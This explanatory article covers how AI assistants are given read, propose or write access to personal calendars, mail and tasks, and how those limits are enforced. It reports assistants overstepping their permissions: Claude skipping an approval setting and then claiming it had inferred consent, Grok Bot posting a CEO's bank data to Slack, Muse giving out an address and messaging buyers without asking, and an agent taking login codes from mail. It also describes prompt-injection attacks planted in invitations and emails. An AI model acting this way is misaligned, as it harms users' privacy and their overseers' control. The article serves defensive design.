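# Read, propose and write access for AI assistants that work on personal records

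## Personal records and the levels of access an assistant can have

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT began as programs that answered questions in a chat window. People now connect them to their calendars, mailboxes, task lists and notes, so that the assistant can look up a free afternoon or tick off a finished errand. Whoever sets up the connection has to decide what the assistant can do with these records. Some assistants can only read them, others can propose changes for the person to accept or refuse, and others can make changes themselves.

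A person has a dentist appointment on Thursday from 10:00 to 10:45 and a team review with four colleagues the same day from 10:30 to 11:30. Their task list has 40 open tasks, 12 of them overdue. On Monday, they type to an assistant, "Move the dentist so it stops clashing with the review, and clear out the overdue tasks." The result of this ordinary request depends mostly on the access the assistant has.

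### Canonical records

A canonical record is the copy of a fact that people and programs rely on and use to correct other copies. If a sticky note lists a review for Thursday at 11:00 and the calendar lists it for 10:30, most people trust the calendar and throw away the note. Engineers call the application that holds the canonical record the system of record.

One appointment can involve two canonical records with different owners. A patient uses their calendar to know where to be on Thursday, while the dentist's clinic uses its booking system to know when the dentist is free, and the same appointment appears in both. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide to designing such assistants, makes the related point that an assistant may keep a task record linking an email to a calendar event, but that this link replaces neither.

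A mistake in a chat reply does little until somebody acts on it. If the assistant says that a 10:30 meeting starts at 11:30, the person can check the calendar. But if the assistant writes 11:30 into the calendar, the person can no longer find the right time there. The phone's reminder comes an hour late, a colleague books over the real meeting, and the assistant plans around the wrong time in its next session. The entry gives no sign of the mistake because it looks the same as one the person typed.

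### How an assistant reaches a record

A language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a calendar. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a model without this access guesses at a situation it cannot see and suggests a list of steps, which the person carries out one by one.

A tool is one operation that the program around the model makes available to it, such as "list events" or "delete task". Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text so far and passes everything back to the model, which either makes another call or replies to the person. This cycle is the assistant's loop. "Assistant" here means the model and the program together.

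To move the dentist appointment, the assistant might first list Thursday's events, which would return both appointments with their times and identifiers. It might then list Friday's events to find a gap. A third call would update the dentist event, giving its identifier and the new times. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, fields left out of such a call stay the same, so the event would keep the clinic's address. None of these calls contacts the clinic, which would still expect the patient on Thursday at ten.

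A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. An assistant therefore works from what its calls have retrieved, which might be a week of events and the titles of tasks without their comments. The context is lost when a session ends, so the next session starts from the records and any notes the program saved.

If every service described its tools in its own way, each assistant would need separate code for each service. To avoid this, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced a common format in 2024 called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its own documentation compares to a USB-C port. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host is the assistant's program, and a server is a program that offers tools, for instance for one person's calendar. The host runs one client, a small connecting component, for each server. The client gets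 the list of tools from its server, and the host combines the tools from all its servers into one collection for the model. When the model produces a call, the client sends it to the right server and brings back the result. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits in July 2026. Automated builds probably account for many of those, so the figure is better evidence of how widely developers have adopted the protocol than of how many people have connected a calendar.

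Google's calendar server has separate tools for listing, creating, updating, deleting and responding to events, according to Google's *MCP Reference*. This makes levels of access practical, because a program can offer the model the listing tool without the deleting one.

### The levels

In order of how much the assistant can do to the canonical record, the levels run as follows.

| Level | What the assistant can do | What becomes of the request |
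|---|---|---|
| No access | Answer from what the person types | It gives advice; the person opens both applications and does the work |
| Read | List and search records | It finds the 15-minute overlap, names free slots and lists the 12 tasks; the person makes every change |
| Read plus a notebook | Also keep notes in a store of its own | The same, and the next session can pick up where this one stopped |
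| Propose | Submit a suggested change | It suggests a new time and 12 task changes; each takes effect only if someone or something else accepts it |
| Restricted write | Change records within a limit, such as create only, one calendar or one list | With create-only access it can add the dentist at a new time but cannot remove the old event |
| Full write | Create, edit and delete | It moves the event, clears the tasks and reports afterwards |

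A read-only role protects records from change but does nothing to keep them secret, so the order of the access levels does not measure danger. ActivityInfo's *Understanding permissions for AI assistants*, written for customers of a database product, warns that a read-only role is "not a safe role" for an assistant, because the assistant can still read every record the role covers, including free text and personal data. Those records may also contain text that the assistant wrongly obeys as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection.

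*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal assistants, lets the assistant use its own memory and workspace tools without approval, on the ground that they cannot affect anything outside. For every call to an outside tool, the framework shows the person the action and its inputs and waits for consent. *SemaClaw* argues for this split on practical grounds, because an assistant that asked before each call would be unusable. Writing a note does not change a calendar, but the note can still cause harm later if the assistant comes to treat it as canonical. AI Engineer recounts a case in which a person had discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternatives and visited only Thailand, but the assistant's memory recorded trips to both. Any suggestion that drew on that memory would have started from a false fact.

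Developers build proposal access either by giving the assistant a tool that can only propose changes or by making the ordinary write tool pause for a person's approval. Pimcore, a system for managing content and data, has a tool of the first kind, which checks a suggested update and stores it without changing the object. According to Pimcore's *HITL Proposals*, direct writing is a separate permission that an administrator has to grant. MCP has supported the second method since its July 2026 version by letting a server answer a call with a request for input, after which the client repeats the call with the person's answer attached. With both methods, the record stays unchanged until the person agrees. Applying an accepted proposal to the canonical record is called the commit.

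An assistant that can save email drafts but never send them still has a restricted kind of write access. As AI Engineer points out, a draft saved in Gmail is already a stored record in the mailbox. Text that the assistant composes in the chat window is only a proposal, because it changes no records.

Restricted write access covers many arrangements. ChatPRD's *How to Safely Delegate Calendar Scheduling to an AI Agent* describes one in which the assistant has its own email account and calendar and can read the person's calendar but not edit it. The person forwards the one email about the event, and the assistant creates the event on its own calendar and sends the person an invitation. This works well for new events, but it would not settle the dentist clash, because the old appointment is on the calendar that the assistant cannot edit.

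Asana, a product for managing tasks, offers its built-in assistants a commenter level that does not exactly match any of the rows above. Asana's *Understanding access control for AI Teammates* lists viewers, who can only read tasks; commenters, who can also post comments but cannot create or edit tasks; and editors, who can create, edit and complete tasks. A commenter could write "this looks finished, shall we close it?" under each of the 12 overdue tasks. Each comment would propose a change, but there would be nothing to commit, so the person would have to make the change by hand.

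Full write access can affect more than the person's own records. One sample request in Google's reference for the update tool adds a colleague to tomorrow's meeting. If the request had been to move the review instead of the dentist appointment, the change would have affected four other people. Such a consequence outside the person's own records is called an external effect.

### One assistant, several levels

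A person can give the same assistant different levels of access to different records. For example, it may read mail, propose calendar changes and write directly to the task list. The dentist's new time would then wait for the person's approval, while the 12 overdue tasks would change at once. That may or may not be what the person wants, since "clear out" could mean delete, mark as done or give a new date.

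Permissions are usually divided first into reading and writing. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses 15 permissions for office assistants and separates reading from writing wherever the risks differ. Reading mainly risks leaking data, while writing risks lasting changes and impersonation. The paper gives email separate permissions for reading and for sending outside the company. It has a permission to read databases but none to write to them, because the policy of TechCorp, the company in its synthetic dataset, never lets an assistant do so. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar division for personal assistants, arranging permissions in a tree with separate entries for reading the inbox, sending email, reading events, reading contacts and writing notes.

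Access can also be limited to part of a record collection. In the prototype that *AC4A* (2026) describes, a person can type a request to let the assistant see the calendar for July 2026, and the system turns it into a formal permission to read only that month. Permission for a period also covers the shorter periods within it, so if a person grants access to October, later grants access to all of 2026 and then removes the October permission, the assistant can still read October.

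It is less clear how people would set these levels for themselves. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 58.9% would never grant an assistant access to email or other personal information, which corresponds to the first row of the table, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. In the accompanying interviews, several participants were more careful about permission to write, and especially to delete. However, respondents who mostly want help with code have little reason to give an assistant access to their email, and people who want help organizing their week might well answer differently.

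### Earlier calendar assistants

Researchers were already dividing control over a calendar between person and program in the early 1990s. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned scheduling habits from ordinary use. From June 1991 a secretary used it to manage a faculty member's meetings. As the user entered an appointment, the program suggested values for its fields, and the user could override any of them. When a user changed a suggested 60 minutes to 30, the program used the correction as a training example. In present terms, the program had propose access, one field at a time. The evidence came from about five user-years of use by a handful of people. In 1999 Eric Horvitz's LookOut extended the idea to turning emails into calendar entries. It proposed entries that the person could edit,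 and decided each time whether to help, ask or hold back.

In 2004, a group at SRI International, a research institute in California, was working on a calendar agent meant to let a person keep control of some decisions and hand over others. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, described its successor, PTIME, a year later. At each decision point in a scheduling procedure, such as choosing among possible meeting times, PTIME could decide automatically, ask the person, postpone the decision or take some other action. The level of access thus varied from decision to decision, whereas a permission today usually covers a whole type of record. The designers also expected PTIME to make more of the choices alone as it learned a person's preferences and the person came to trust it.

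PTIME became the calendar component of PExA, the Project Execution Assistant, which Karen Myers and colleagues described in 2007. PExA managed both tasks and time, and it acted on work that the person had explicitly assigned to it. People could set its limits in advance, for example by requiring it to get permission before scheduling any meeting after five o'clock. This is an early example of a standing rule, a decision made once for a whole kind of action. PExA changed calendars and sent email, but its purchases and conference registrations were simulated. Its developers had run only informal studies of parts of the system. In those studies, people showed little tolerance for bad scheduling suggestions, which were most likely at the start, before the program had learned anything about the person using it.

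## How access limits are set and enforced

Suppose the dentist cancels, and the person with the crowded Thursday types, "Delete the dentist appointment." The model lists Thursday's events, finds the appointment and produces a call to the calendar's delete tool with that event's identifier. If it copies the team review's identifier by mistake, the call differs only in a string of letters and digits.

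A call to delete a calendar event goes from the model to the host, in some workplaces through a proxy, and then to Google's server. At the host, the delete tool may be missing from the tool list, or a setting may require the person's approval. The proxy can refuse to pass the call on. The server can reject the call because the assistant's access token lacks the right scope or because the person has no right to change the event, and it can also request confirmation. An instruction to the model such as "never delete anything" makes a deletion call less likely but does not block any call the model makes.

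### The tool list and the approval setting

If the host leaves the delete tool off the list it passes to the model, the host cannot run any deletion the model requests. Google's calendar server has separate tools for creating and deleting events, so the list can allow additions and rule out deletions. It cannot allow the model to delete the dentist appointment but not the review, because both deletions use the same tool. If the update tool stays on the list, the model could also still move the review to three in the morning.

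A host can also attach a setting to each tool. Claude has three: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested how such settings work in practice in five products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop assistant Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a remote browser), and OpenAI's desktop agent Codex. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the purpose and gave the desktop programs a folder of files. They started a new session for each setting, asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and finally withdrew the permission to check whether the assistant had lost its access.

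Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's log, the program had marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and disclosed it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026; they report no reply. When they asked Claude why it had not asked, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They conclude that this setting sometimes uses an automated reviewer, a language model that decides in the person's place, and that a person can turn it off only by blocking the tool.

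The log is good evidence that the program skipped the prompt. The evidence about why is weaker, because Anthropic's code is closed and a model can be wrong about the program that runs it. A fixed rule exempting drafts could have left the same log entry. The consequences were mild, since the researchers had asked for a draft and nobody else received it. Still, a person who chose "Needs approval" to see every new draft first did not get to do so.

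The other products had different gaps. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve a kind of action in advance. Codex has an automated reviewer that is off by default and, once turned on, applies to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork kept a permission to delete files for as long as the session existed, so reopening an old session brought the permission back. The researchers found no way to withdraw it permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the program.

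ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although the same step needed permission elsewhere. Blocking one tool may therefore not keep an assistant out of a mailbox if it also has a browser. According to Michael and Roesner, an earlier survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang found missing or deceptive options for withdrawing access, and a mismatch between the access people select and the access that takes effect.

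### Proxies

An employer may want limits that do not depend on how each employee sets up their assistant. It can enforce them through a proxy, a program that receives calls from many assistants and forwards the ones it allows. Cloudflare's *MCP governance* describes a proxy portal that lets administrators vet, authorize and audit every interaction between their staff and MCP servers. The portal addresses "Shadow MCP", Cloudflare's term for employees running unmanaged servers against sensitive company data. Google has a similar product, Agent Gateway. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*, the gateway checks each agent's identity against a registry, applies the organization's access policies, refuses outbound connections unless a rule allows them, and screens requests for prompt injection.

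A proxy can take into account which assistant is calling, for whom, with which tool and with which inputs. For example, an administrator could let one scheduling assistant delete events and refuse deletions from every other. But the input of a deletion call is an identifier, so the proxy would have to fetch the event to learn whether it is a dentist appointment or a review. A proxy also controls only the calls that pass through it. If the assistant's program holds an access token that works directly with the calendar service, and nothing else blocks that connection, the program can bypass the proxy.

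### OAuth scopes

The assistant gets its access token through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account with another company without sharing their password. The assistant's developer registers it with Google and receives a client ID. When the person connects the assistant, Google displays a consent screen listing the scopes the assistant requests. If the person agrees, Google issues a token for those scopes, and the assistant attaches it to its calls. The token lasts about an hour. After that, the assistant exchanges a longer-lived refresh token for a new one, or the person has to sign in again.

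Google publishes its scopes for Calendar, Tasks and Gmail. These are the ones that matter most for a personal assistant:

| Scope | What a token with this scope allows |
|---|---|
| calendar.events.freebusy | See when the person is available |
| calendar.events.readonly | View events on all the person's calendars |
| calendar.events | View and edit events on all the person's calendars |
| calendar.events.owned | See, create, change and delete events on calendars the person owns |
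| calendar.app.created | Make secondary calendars, and see, create, change and delete events on those |
| tasks.readonly | View tasks |
| tasks | Create, edit, organize and delete all tasks |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Send email |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without passing through the trash |

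No Google Calendar or Tasks scope lets a program create items without also letting it delete them. An assistant that can add "buy milk" to a task list therefore holds a token that can delete the whole list. Gmail has no scope for drafts alone, because gmail.compose covers both drafting and sending. It does have a scope for sending alone, gmail.send, which doesn't let a program read the mailbox. Unlike Calendar and Tasks, Gmail requires a separate scope, one that grants full control of the mailbox, for permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

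The calendar.app.created scope is the closest to a safe way to add events. An assistant with this scope and calendar.events.readonly could read the person's main calendar and put its suggestions on a secondary one, where its mistakes would not affect the dentist appointment or the review. The assistant could not delete the dentist appointment, because it is on the main calendar.

Google also ranks its Gmail scopes by how much vetting an app needs. The gmail.send scope, which lets an app send email to anyone in the user's name, is in the "sensitive" category. The gmail.readonly scope, which lets an app read the user's whole mailbox, is in the stricter "restricted" category, and an app that stores this data on servers must pass a security assessment.

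A token can permit less or more than the assistant's tools do. Google's setup guide for its MCP servers specifies only three Calendar scopes, all for viewing, so a token with just those scopes cannot authorize a deletion even though the calendar server has a delete tool. For Gmail, the guide specifies gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, and in its example the assistant saves a draft that the person then reviews and sends from Gmail. The assistant's tools limit it to drafting, but a program could use the same token to send the message through Gmail's ordinary programming interface.

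### Checks and confirmations at the service

A service also checks whether the account behind the token is allowed to do what the call asks. According to the guide, Google's MCP servers inherit the user's permissions, so an assistant cannot delete an event from a colleague's calendar if the user can only view that calendar. This check does not protect the user's own records from their assistant, because the user is allowed to delete events from their own calendar.

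The Paypers' *Pliant links spend data to Claude and ChatGPT via MCP* describes a connector whose safeguards are split between the service and the assistant's program. Pliant, which manages company payment cards, checks every call against the role of the employee who connected the assistant. The assistant's program asks for approval before a change, but the employee can switch off these prompts in its settings. The connector itself cannot send money or return full card numbers, and no setting in the assistant's program can change that.

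A service that wants the person's answer for itself can use MCP's request for input, a feature called elicitation. As ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* describes it, the question can come as a form or as a link. For a calendar, the steps would be these:

1. The model calls the delete tool with an event's identifier.
2. The server looks up the event and, before deleting anything, returns a request for input with a question such as "Delete Team review, Thursday 10:30, four guests?"
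3. The host shows the form to the person, who agrees or refuses.
4. The client sends the answer back, and the server deletes the event or leaves it alone.

In step 2 the server takes the event's title from the canonical record. A prompt the host builds from the model's call might contain only the identifier, or an incorrect description written by the model. The server's question lets the person notice if the assistant has picked the review instead of the dentist appointment, an error that the tool list and the scope cannot detect.

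Anthropic made elicitation generally available in Claude on 24 November 2026, according to its *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026) gives two examples. Supabase, a database service, can ask before creating a paid project or running a destructive database command. GitHub, where developers store code, can require the person to type a repository's name before an agent deletes it. Typing the name takes more thought than pressing a button, and a person who believes they are deleting something else is likely to type the wrong name.

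Elicitation still depends on the host. With a form, the person sees the question only if the host displays it, and the server receives whatever answer the client returns. A host could defeat the check by filling in "yes" itself, though a link to a page on the service's own site would make that harder. Claude's support for elicitation also doesn't change the "Needs approval" setting, since elicitation helps only with services whose developers decide to use it.

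### Google's rules of November 2026

Google introduced its scopes when a program holding a token mostly did what its user had just clicked. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as saying that its older interfaces were built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." But an assistant with a valid token may act on a misreading of the user's request or on an instruction hidden in an email.

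On 1 May 2026, Google opened its MCP server for Workspace, which includes Gmail and Calendar, to developers as a public preview (Google, 2026). In August, it added separate agent identities and human approval settings to its own tool for building agents (*New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases*, 2026). On 24 November, it released the MCP servers and a command-line tool for general use, along with rules that require outside agents to use them.

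From 1 February 2027, AI agents must reach Workspace data through the MCP servers or the command-line tool. Conventional applications can keep using the older interfaces. Outside agents need their own client IDs, which let administrators distinguish an agent's actions from those of an ordinary app and withdraw its access separately. To get one, a developer selects the setting "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". The MCP servers reject ordinary clients that lack this setting. One exception is service accounts that an administrator has authorized to act for a whole organization. Those accounts cannot have the setting, but the servers still send them confirmation requests for sensitive calls.

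Help Net Security lists sending emails, changing who can open a file in Google Drive and making bulk edits as operations that need the user's confirmation. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) adds that the prompts follow policies set by a company's administrators, that the email rule applies to messages to people outside the company, and that drafting stays automatic. The rule therefore separates drafting from sending, which Gmail's scopes do not do. Neither report lists deleting a single calendar event as an example, so an assistant might be able to delete the wrong meeting without confirmation, although clearing 12 overdue tasks might count as a bulk edit.

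It is less certain how much the February deadline will restrict agents. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents which keep calling the older interfaces directly will be held to the free tier's quotas, whatever their developer pays. For the MCP servers, that tier allows up to 5,000 requests a day for each project and service. A similar quota would hamper a company that processes thousands of mailboxes but would hardly slow an assistant that deletes one event. The rules also rely on developers to declare their agents. A developer who registered an agent as an ordinary application would break Google's terms, but the token would keep working until Google noticed.

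Google plans to add approvals that expire after a set time, and a way for users as well as administrators to review what an agent has done and withdraw its access. It also plans to let both groups block outside agents from particular emails, files and folders. This control would be finer than any scope in the table, but it would not limit which of two events an agent may delete, because it applies only to what the agent can retrieve.

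### Finer permissions in research systems

Researchers have proposed many ways to let people set limits that suit them. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule doesn't suit a traveller who uses a specialist booking service or one who never wants to share a passport number. They began with 30 papers and systems and kept the 21 that dealt with tool-calling agents, described a concrete mechanism and let policies differ from user to user. They sorted these by how each carries out the steps from a person's preference to a blocked tool call.

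| Step | Approaches, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Specification: how a person states a policy | Not at all; in ordinary language; by labelling data as private or public; from a fixed menu; as structured rules; as any program they care to write |
| Derivation: how the system gets its internal policy | Without any input from the person; a model predicts it from the request; a model translates the person's statement; fixed code translates it; the system uses the statement as it stands |
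| Enforcement: how the system catches a violation | No mechanism; the outside tool's own check; a model's judgment; code that a model writes for each request; code that a model writes once from the policy; ordinary code; the person's decision each time |

Twelve of the 21 systems try to save the person effort. Six of these accept policies in ordinary language, five predict a policy from the request or other context, and one extrapolates from a few past decisions. Eleven systems express policies in a formal notation that a program can check for errors. Twelve enforce policies by fixed code or by asking the person, so that the same call gets the same result each time. No system combines effort-saving, formal notation and this kind of enforcement. Only six clearly let a person change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The commercial products did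 better at letting people change or withdraw permissions, despite Cowork's lasting permissions.

*AC4A*, one of the 21, lets a person open a single month of their calendar to an assistant. It criticizes present systems for giving an agent either all of a service or none of it. That is overstated for Google Calendar, which has read-only scopes, but fair for write access. Each permission in *AC4A* combines a part of the records with an action, usually read, write or create. Create permission lets an assistant add new events but not change or delete old ones, a distinction that Google's Calendar scopes lack.

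The calendar's developers decide how to divide its records, for example into a tree of years, months and days or into intervals of time. They also supply a function that takes the part of the records a call needs and a part the person has granted, and returns whatever the grant doesn't cover. When a call arrives, *AC4A* works out what the call needs and subtracts each granted permission in turn. It lets the call run only if nothing remains uncovered for any action the call requires.

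In the Thursday example, this check can catch a wrong identifier. The person grants write permission for 10:00 to 10:45. Deleting the dentist appointment needs exactly that interval, so the call runs. Deleting the review needs 10:30 to 11:30, which leaves 10:45 to 11:30 uncovered, so *AC4A* blocks the call. If the calendar's developers had chosen the tree of days, the smallest possible grant would be all of Thursday, which would also cover the review.

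The same check works for agents that use a web browser, because *AC4A* intercepts their clicks as well as their calls to a programming interface. On sites whose developers take part, this would close the kind of gap that ChatGPT's agent mode left open.

*AC4A* treats the assistant as untrusted and the application as trusted. If a calendar wrongly reports that deleting an event needs only read permission, the check passes and the assistant can delete the event. Even when the check is correct, an assistant that may read only this week can infer next week's meeting from the word "weekly" in an event's details. Michael and Roesner count *AC4A* among the two systems that come closest to meeting all three of their aims. However, they note that it lacks a worked-out formal notation, and that it enforces limits through functions that each application's developers write and that might themselves call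 a language model.

Precise permissions require the person to say in advance what the assistant may touch. To move the dentist appointment to Friday, they would have to grant write permission for the old time and create permission for the new one before the assistant had found a free slot, or stop to grant the second permission afterwards. Typing the request in ordinary language is quicker than filling in a form, but a language model translates it into a permission, so the person should check that the interval it produced is the one they meant.

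## What an assistant can do, and leak, with read access only

A person who does not want to work out write permissions in advance can give the assistant read access only and make every change by hand. Read access is enough for most of the work on the crowded Thursday. The assistant can find the clash, the free slots and the overdue tasks, then draft a plan for the day that fits two short tasks in before ten o'clock. If the plan is bad, the person loses a few minutes, but no records change.

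### Answers drawn from many records

Assistants with read access are most useful when a person has too many records to look through. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes an example from xAI in which its agent, Grok Bot, searches a year of bank and card transactions for subscriptions, price increases and overlapping services. In The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, Vlad Stan, who runs a children's learning platform with no other employees, has an agent that checks balances, failed payments and refunds and sends him a report each morning. Sometimes the assistant finds something nobody asked about. In Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, a user of the personal agent Instinct said it spotted a tax notice in his mail and recognised that he had not completed the reconciliation. Reading was not enough to settle the matter, so the agent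 had to ask for his login details.

An assistant needs only a few events to answer a question about one Thursday, but it needs the whole year's to answer "What was my busiest week last year?" Copying that many events into a model's context is slow, and the model can easily drop one. In *Answering is Easy—When You Have the Data*, software consultant Paolo Scanferla put the busiest-week question to several assistants connected to Google Calendar. ChatGPT fetched the events page by page, wrote them into a short program and ran it. After 1 minute 17 seconds it gave the right answer, the week of 12 August 2024, with 14 events. Gemini's calendar tool returned only the first 60 events, and Gemini warned that the busiest week might be a different one.

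Scanferla's own program, Superego, keeps a copy of the calendar in a database on the person's device. It answers the same question as follows:

1. Superego asks the model to write a function that takes in all the events and returns the answer.
2. It reads every event from the local database.
3. It runs the function in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the device.
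4. It passes the result back to the model, which writes the reply.

Superego gave the same answer in under four seconds, using an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The model wrote code that sorted events into weeks and counted them, so it didn't need to read any events. Superego's developer made the comparison, using only one question. "Last year" in that question meant 2024, so the comparison dates from 2025, and the other assistants may have improved since.

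Writing a query does not remove all errors. The function in Scanferla's example discards events that start outside 2024 before it sorts the rest into weeks, so the week beginning Monday 30 December 2024 contains only two days of events. If New Year was busy, the count for that week would be too low. The local copy also isn't the canonical record, so if the clinic moves the appointment after the last synchronisation, the assistant will plan around the old time until the copy is next updated.

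Other errors come from records the assistant misreads or cannot read. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal article by Katherine Bindley, a mother let Meta's agent Muse keep the guest list for her son's birthday party. Muse merged two invited children with the same first name, and she caught the mistake when she checked the list. A father in the same article gave up on using Muse to manage his three children's activities because the schedules were spread over team apps, WhatsApp, texts and email. An assistant that sees only the calendar will report an afternoon as free even if the ski team's app lists a practice then. The person can't tell that this answer is wrong without opening the app.

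### How data leaves a read-only connection

An assistant's other tools determine what it can do with the contents of a mailbox or bank account after reading them. If it can search the web, the search company receives its search terms. If it can open web pages, the server receives each address it requests, and an address can contain text from a private record. An assistant can leak records more directly if it can send email, post in a chat or pass messages to another agent.

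Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, gave one of his two Grok Bot agents, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts and linked the other, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack chat. An employee then sent him a screenshot of a team message that, according to Mint, showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see the message for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*.

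The finance agent had no access to Slack. Heute explains that the two agents could communicate, and that the second chose the executives' channel because the first had the title "CFO". Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to the agents' sharing one cloud computer. Mac wrote on X that nobody had prompted the post, and in a later message that the agent had mishandled an ambiguous instruction, confusing chat groups with similar names. The trigger is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that data from a read-only connection reached an agent that could post. The bank connection itself worked as labelled, since no money moved.

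Muse leaked a home address through an ordinary reply. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although he was out. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse gave out the address without permission. But according to the Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Robb learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

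Muse needed more than read access for this job, because a seller has to answer buyers. But the harm to Robb's privacy came from combining two abilities that each seem harmless, reading a profile and replying to a message. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats privacy as a question of whether it is appropriate for a particular fact about a person to reach a particular recipient, given the task and the relationship. Robb's address could properly go to a buyer with whom he had agreed a pickup, and Mac's balances to Mac. A permission that covers only reading bank accounts does not specify who may receive the information in them.

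Permissions for single records also don't cover what an assistant can infer by combining them. In early tests, Muse inferred the location of a user's family from an Amazon shipping address, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026). Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out in the Los Angeles Times that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

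Withdrawing read access does not take back data the assistant has already read. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that a user received a summary of his emails some hours after he had disconnected Instinct from his Google account. The agent told him it had stored the messages in plain text for later searches. An agent's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but the terms of service also allow the company to keep using data it has already indexed after a user disconnects a service. Users who want the copies deleted have to follow a separate procedure. A person can often spot and reverse a wrong change made with write access, but nobody can undo a disclosure, such as a colleague reading a bank balance.

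### Instructions planted in mail and invitations

Mac and Robb lost control of their data without an attacker, but prompt injection lets an outsider cause a leak deliberately. When a person asks what is on for Thursday, the model receives the question together with the text of Thursday's events. Developers mark which part is which and train models to follow the person, but the model can still treat a sentence in an event description as an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes AI agents as blurring the line between data and code, which much of older computer security depends on.

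Mail and calendars are exposed because strangers can write to them. Anyone with a person's address can send an email, and many calendars display an invitation before its recipient has answered it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) argues against the belief that attacks on commercial assistants require inside knowledge of the system, expensive equipment or expertise in machine learning. In the paper's attacks, an invitation or email with a simple instruction in its subject was enough. The researchers reported the work through Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. Google acknowledged the research but called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that they work against assistants already in production.

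If the assistant can only read records and reply to its owner, a planted instruction can distort the reply, for example by making a day plan leave out the review. If it also has an outgoing channel, the instruction can make it send private data to the attacker. Access to mail increases the risk further because mail can be used to get into other accounts. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, explains in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that many services send password resets to the inbox, so an agent with access to it may be able to reset a person's bank and shop passwords. Descope sells products in this area, but the mechanism is not in dispute. An assistant with read-only mail and a web browser could request a login code on one site, read it in the mailbox and enter it. Business Insider reported in September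 2026 that an Instinct agent had taken a login code from its user's mail.

Researchers measure the risk by planting instructions in the material an agent handles and counting how often the agent follows them. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a fixed check counted 15.4%. These averages cover many models running without added defences, so a product that filters incoming text may do better. Newer models were not reliably safer than older or smaller ones. By the judge's count, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, its successor GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5-Nano's figure may be low partly because the model was too weak to complete some attacks.

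A model's resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will resist a new one. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested models that summarise email, including two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five common kinds of planted instruction succeeded at most 3% of the time against either model. A sixth kind, which imitates a source of authority, succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4o and 68% against GPT-4.1. The small open model Qwen3-8B followed every kind at least 89% of the time.

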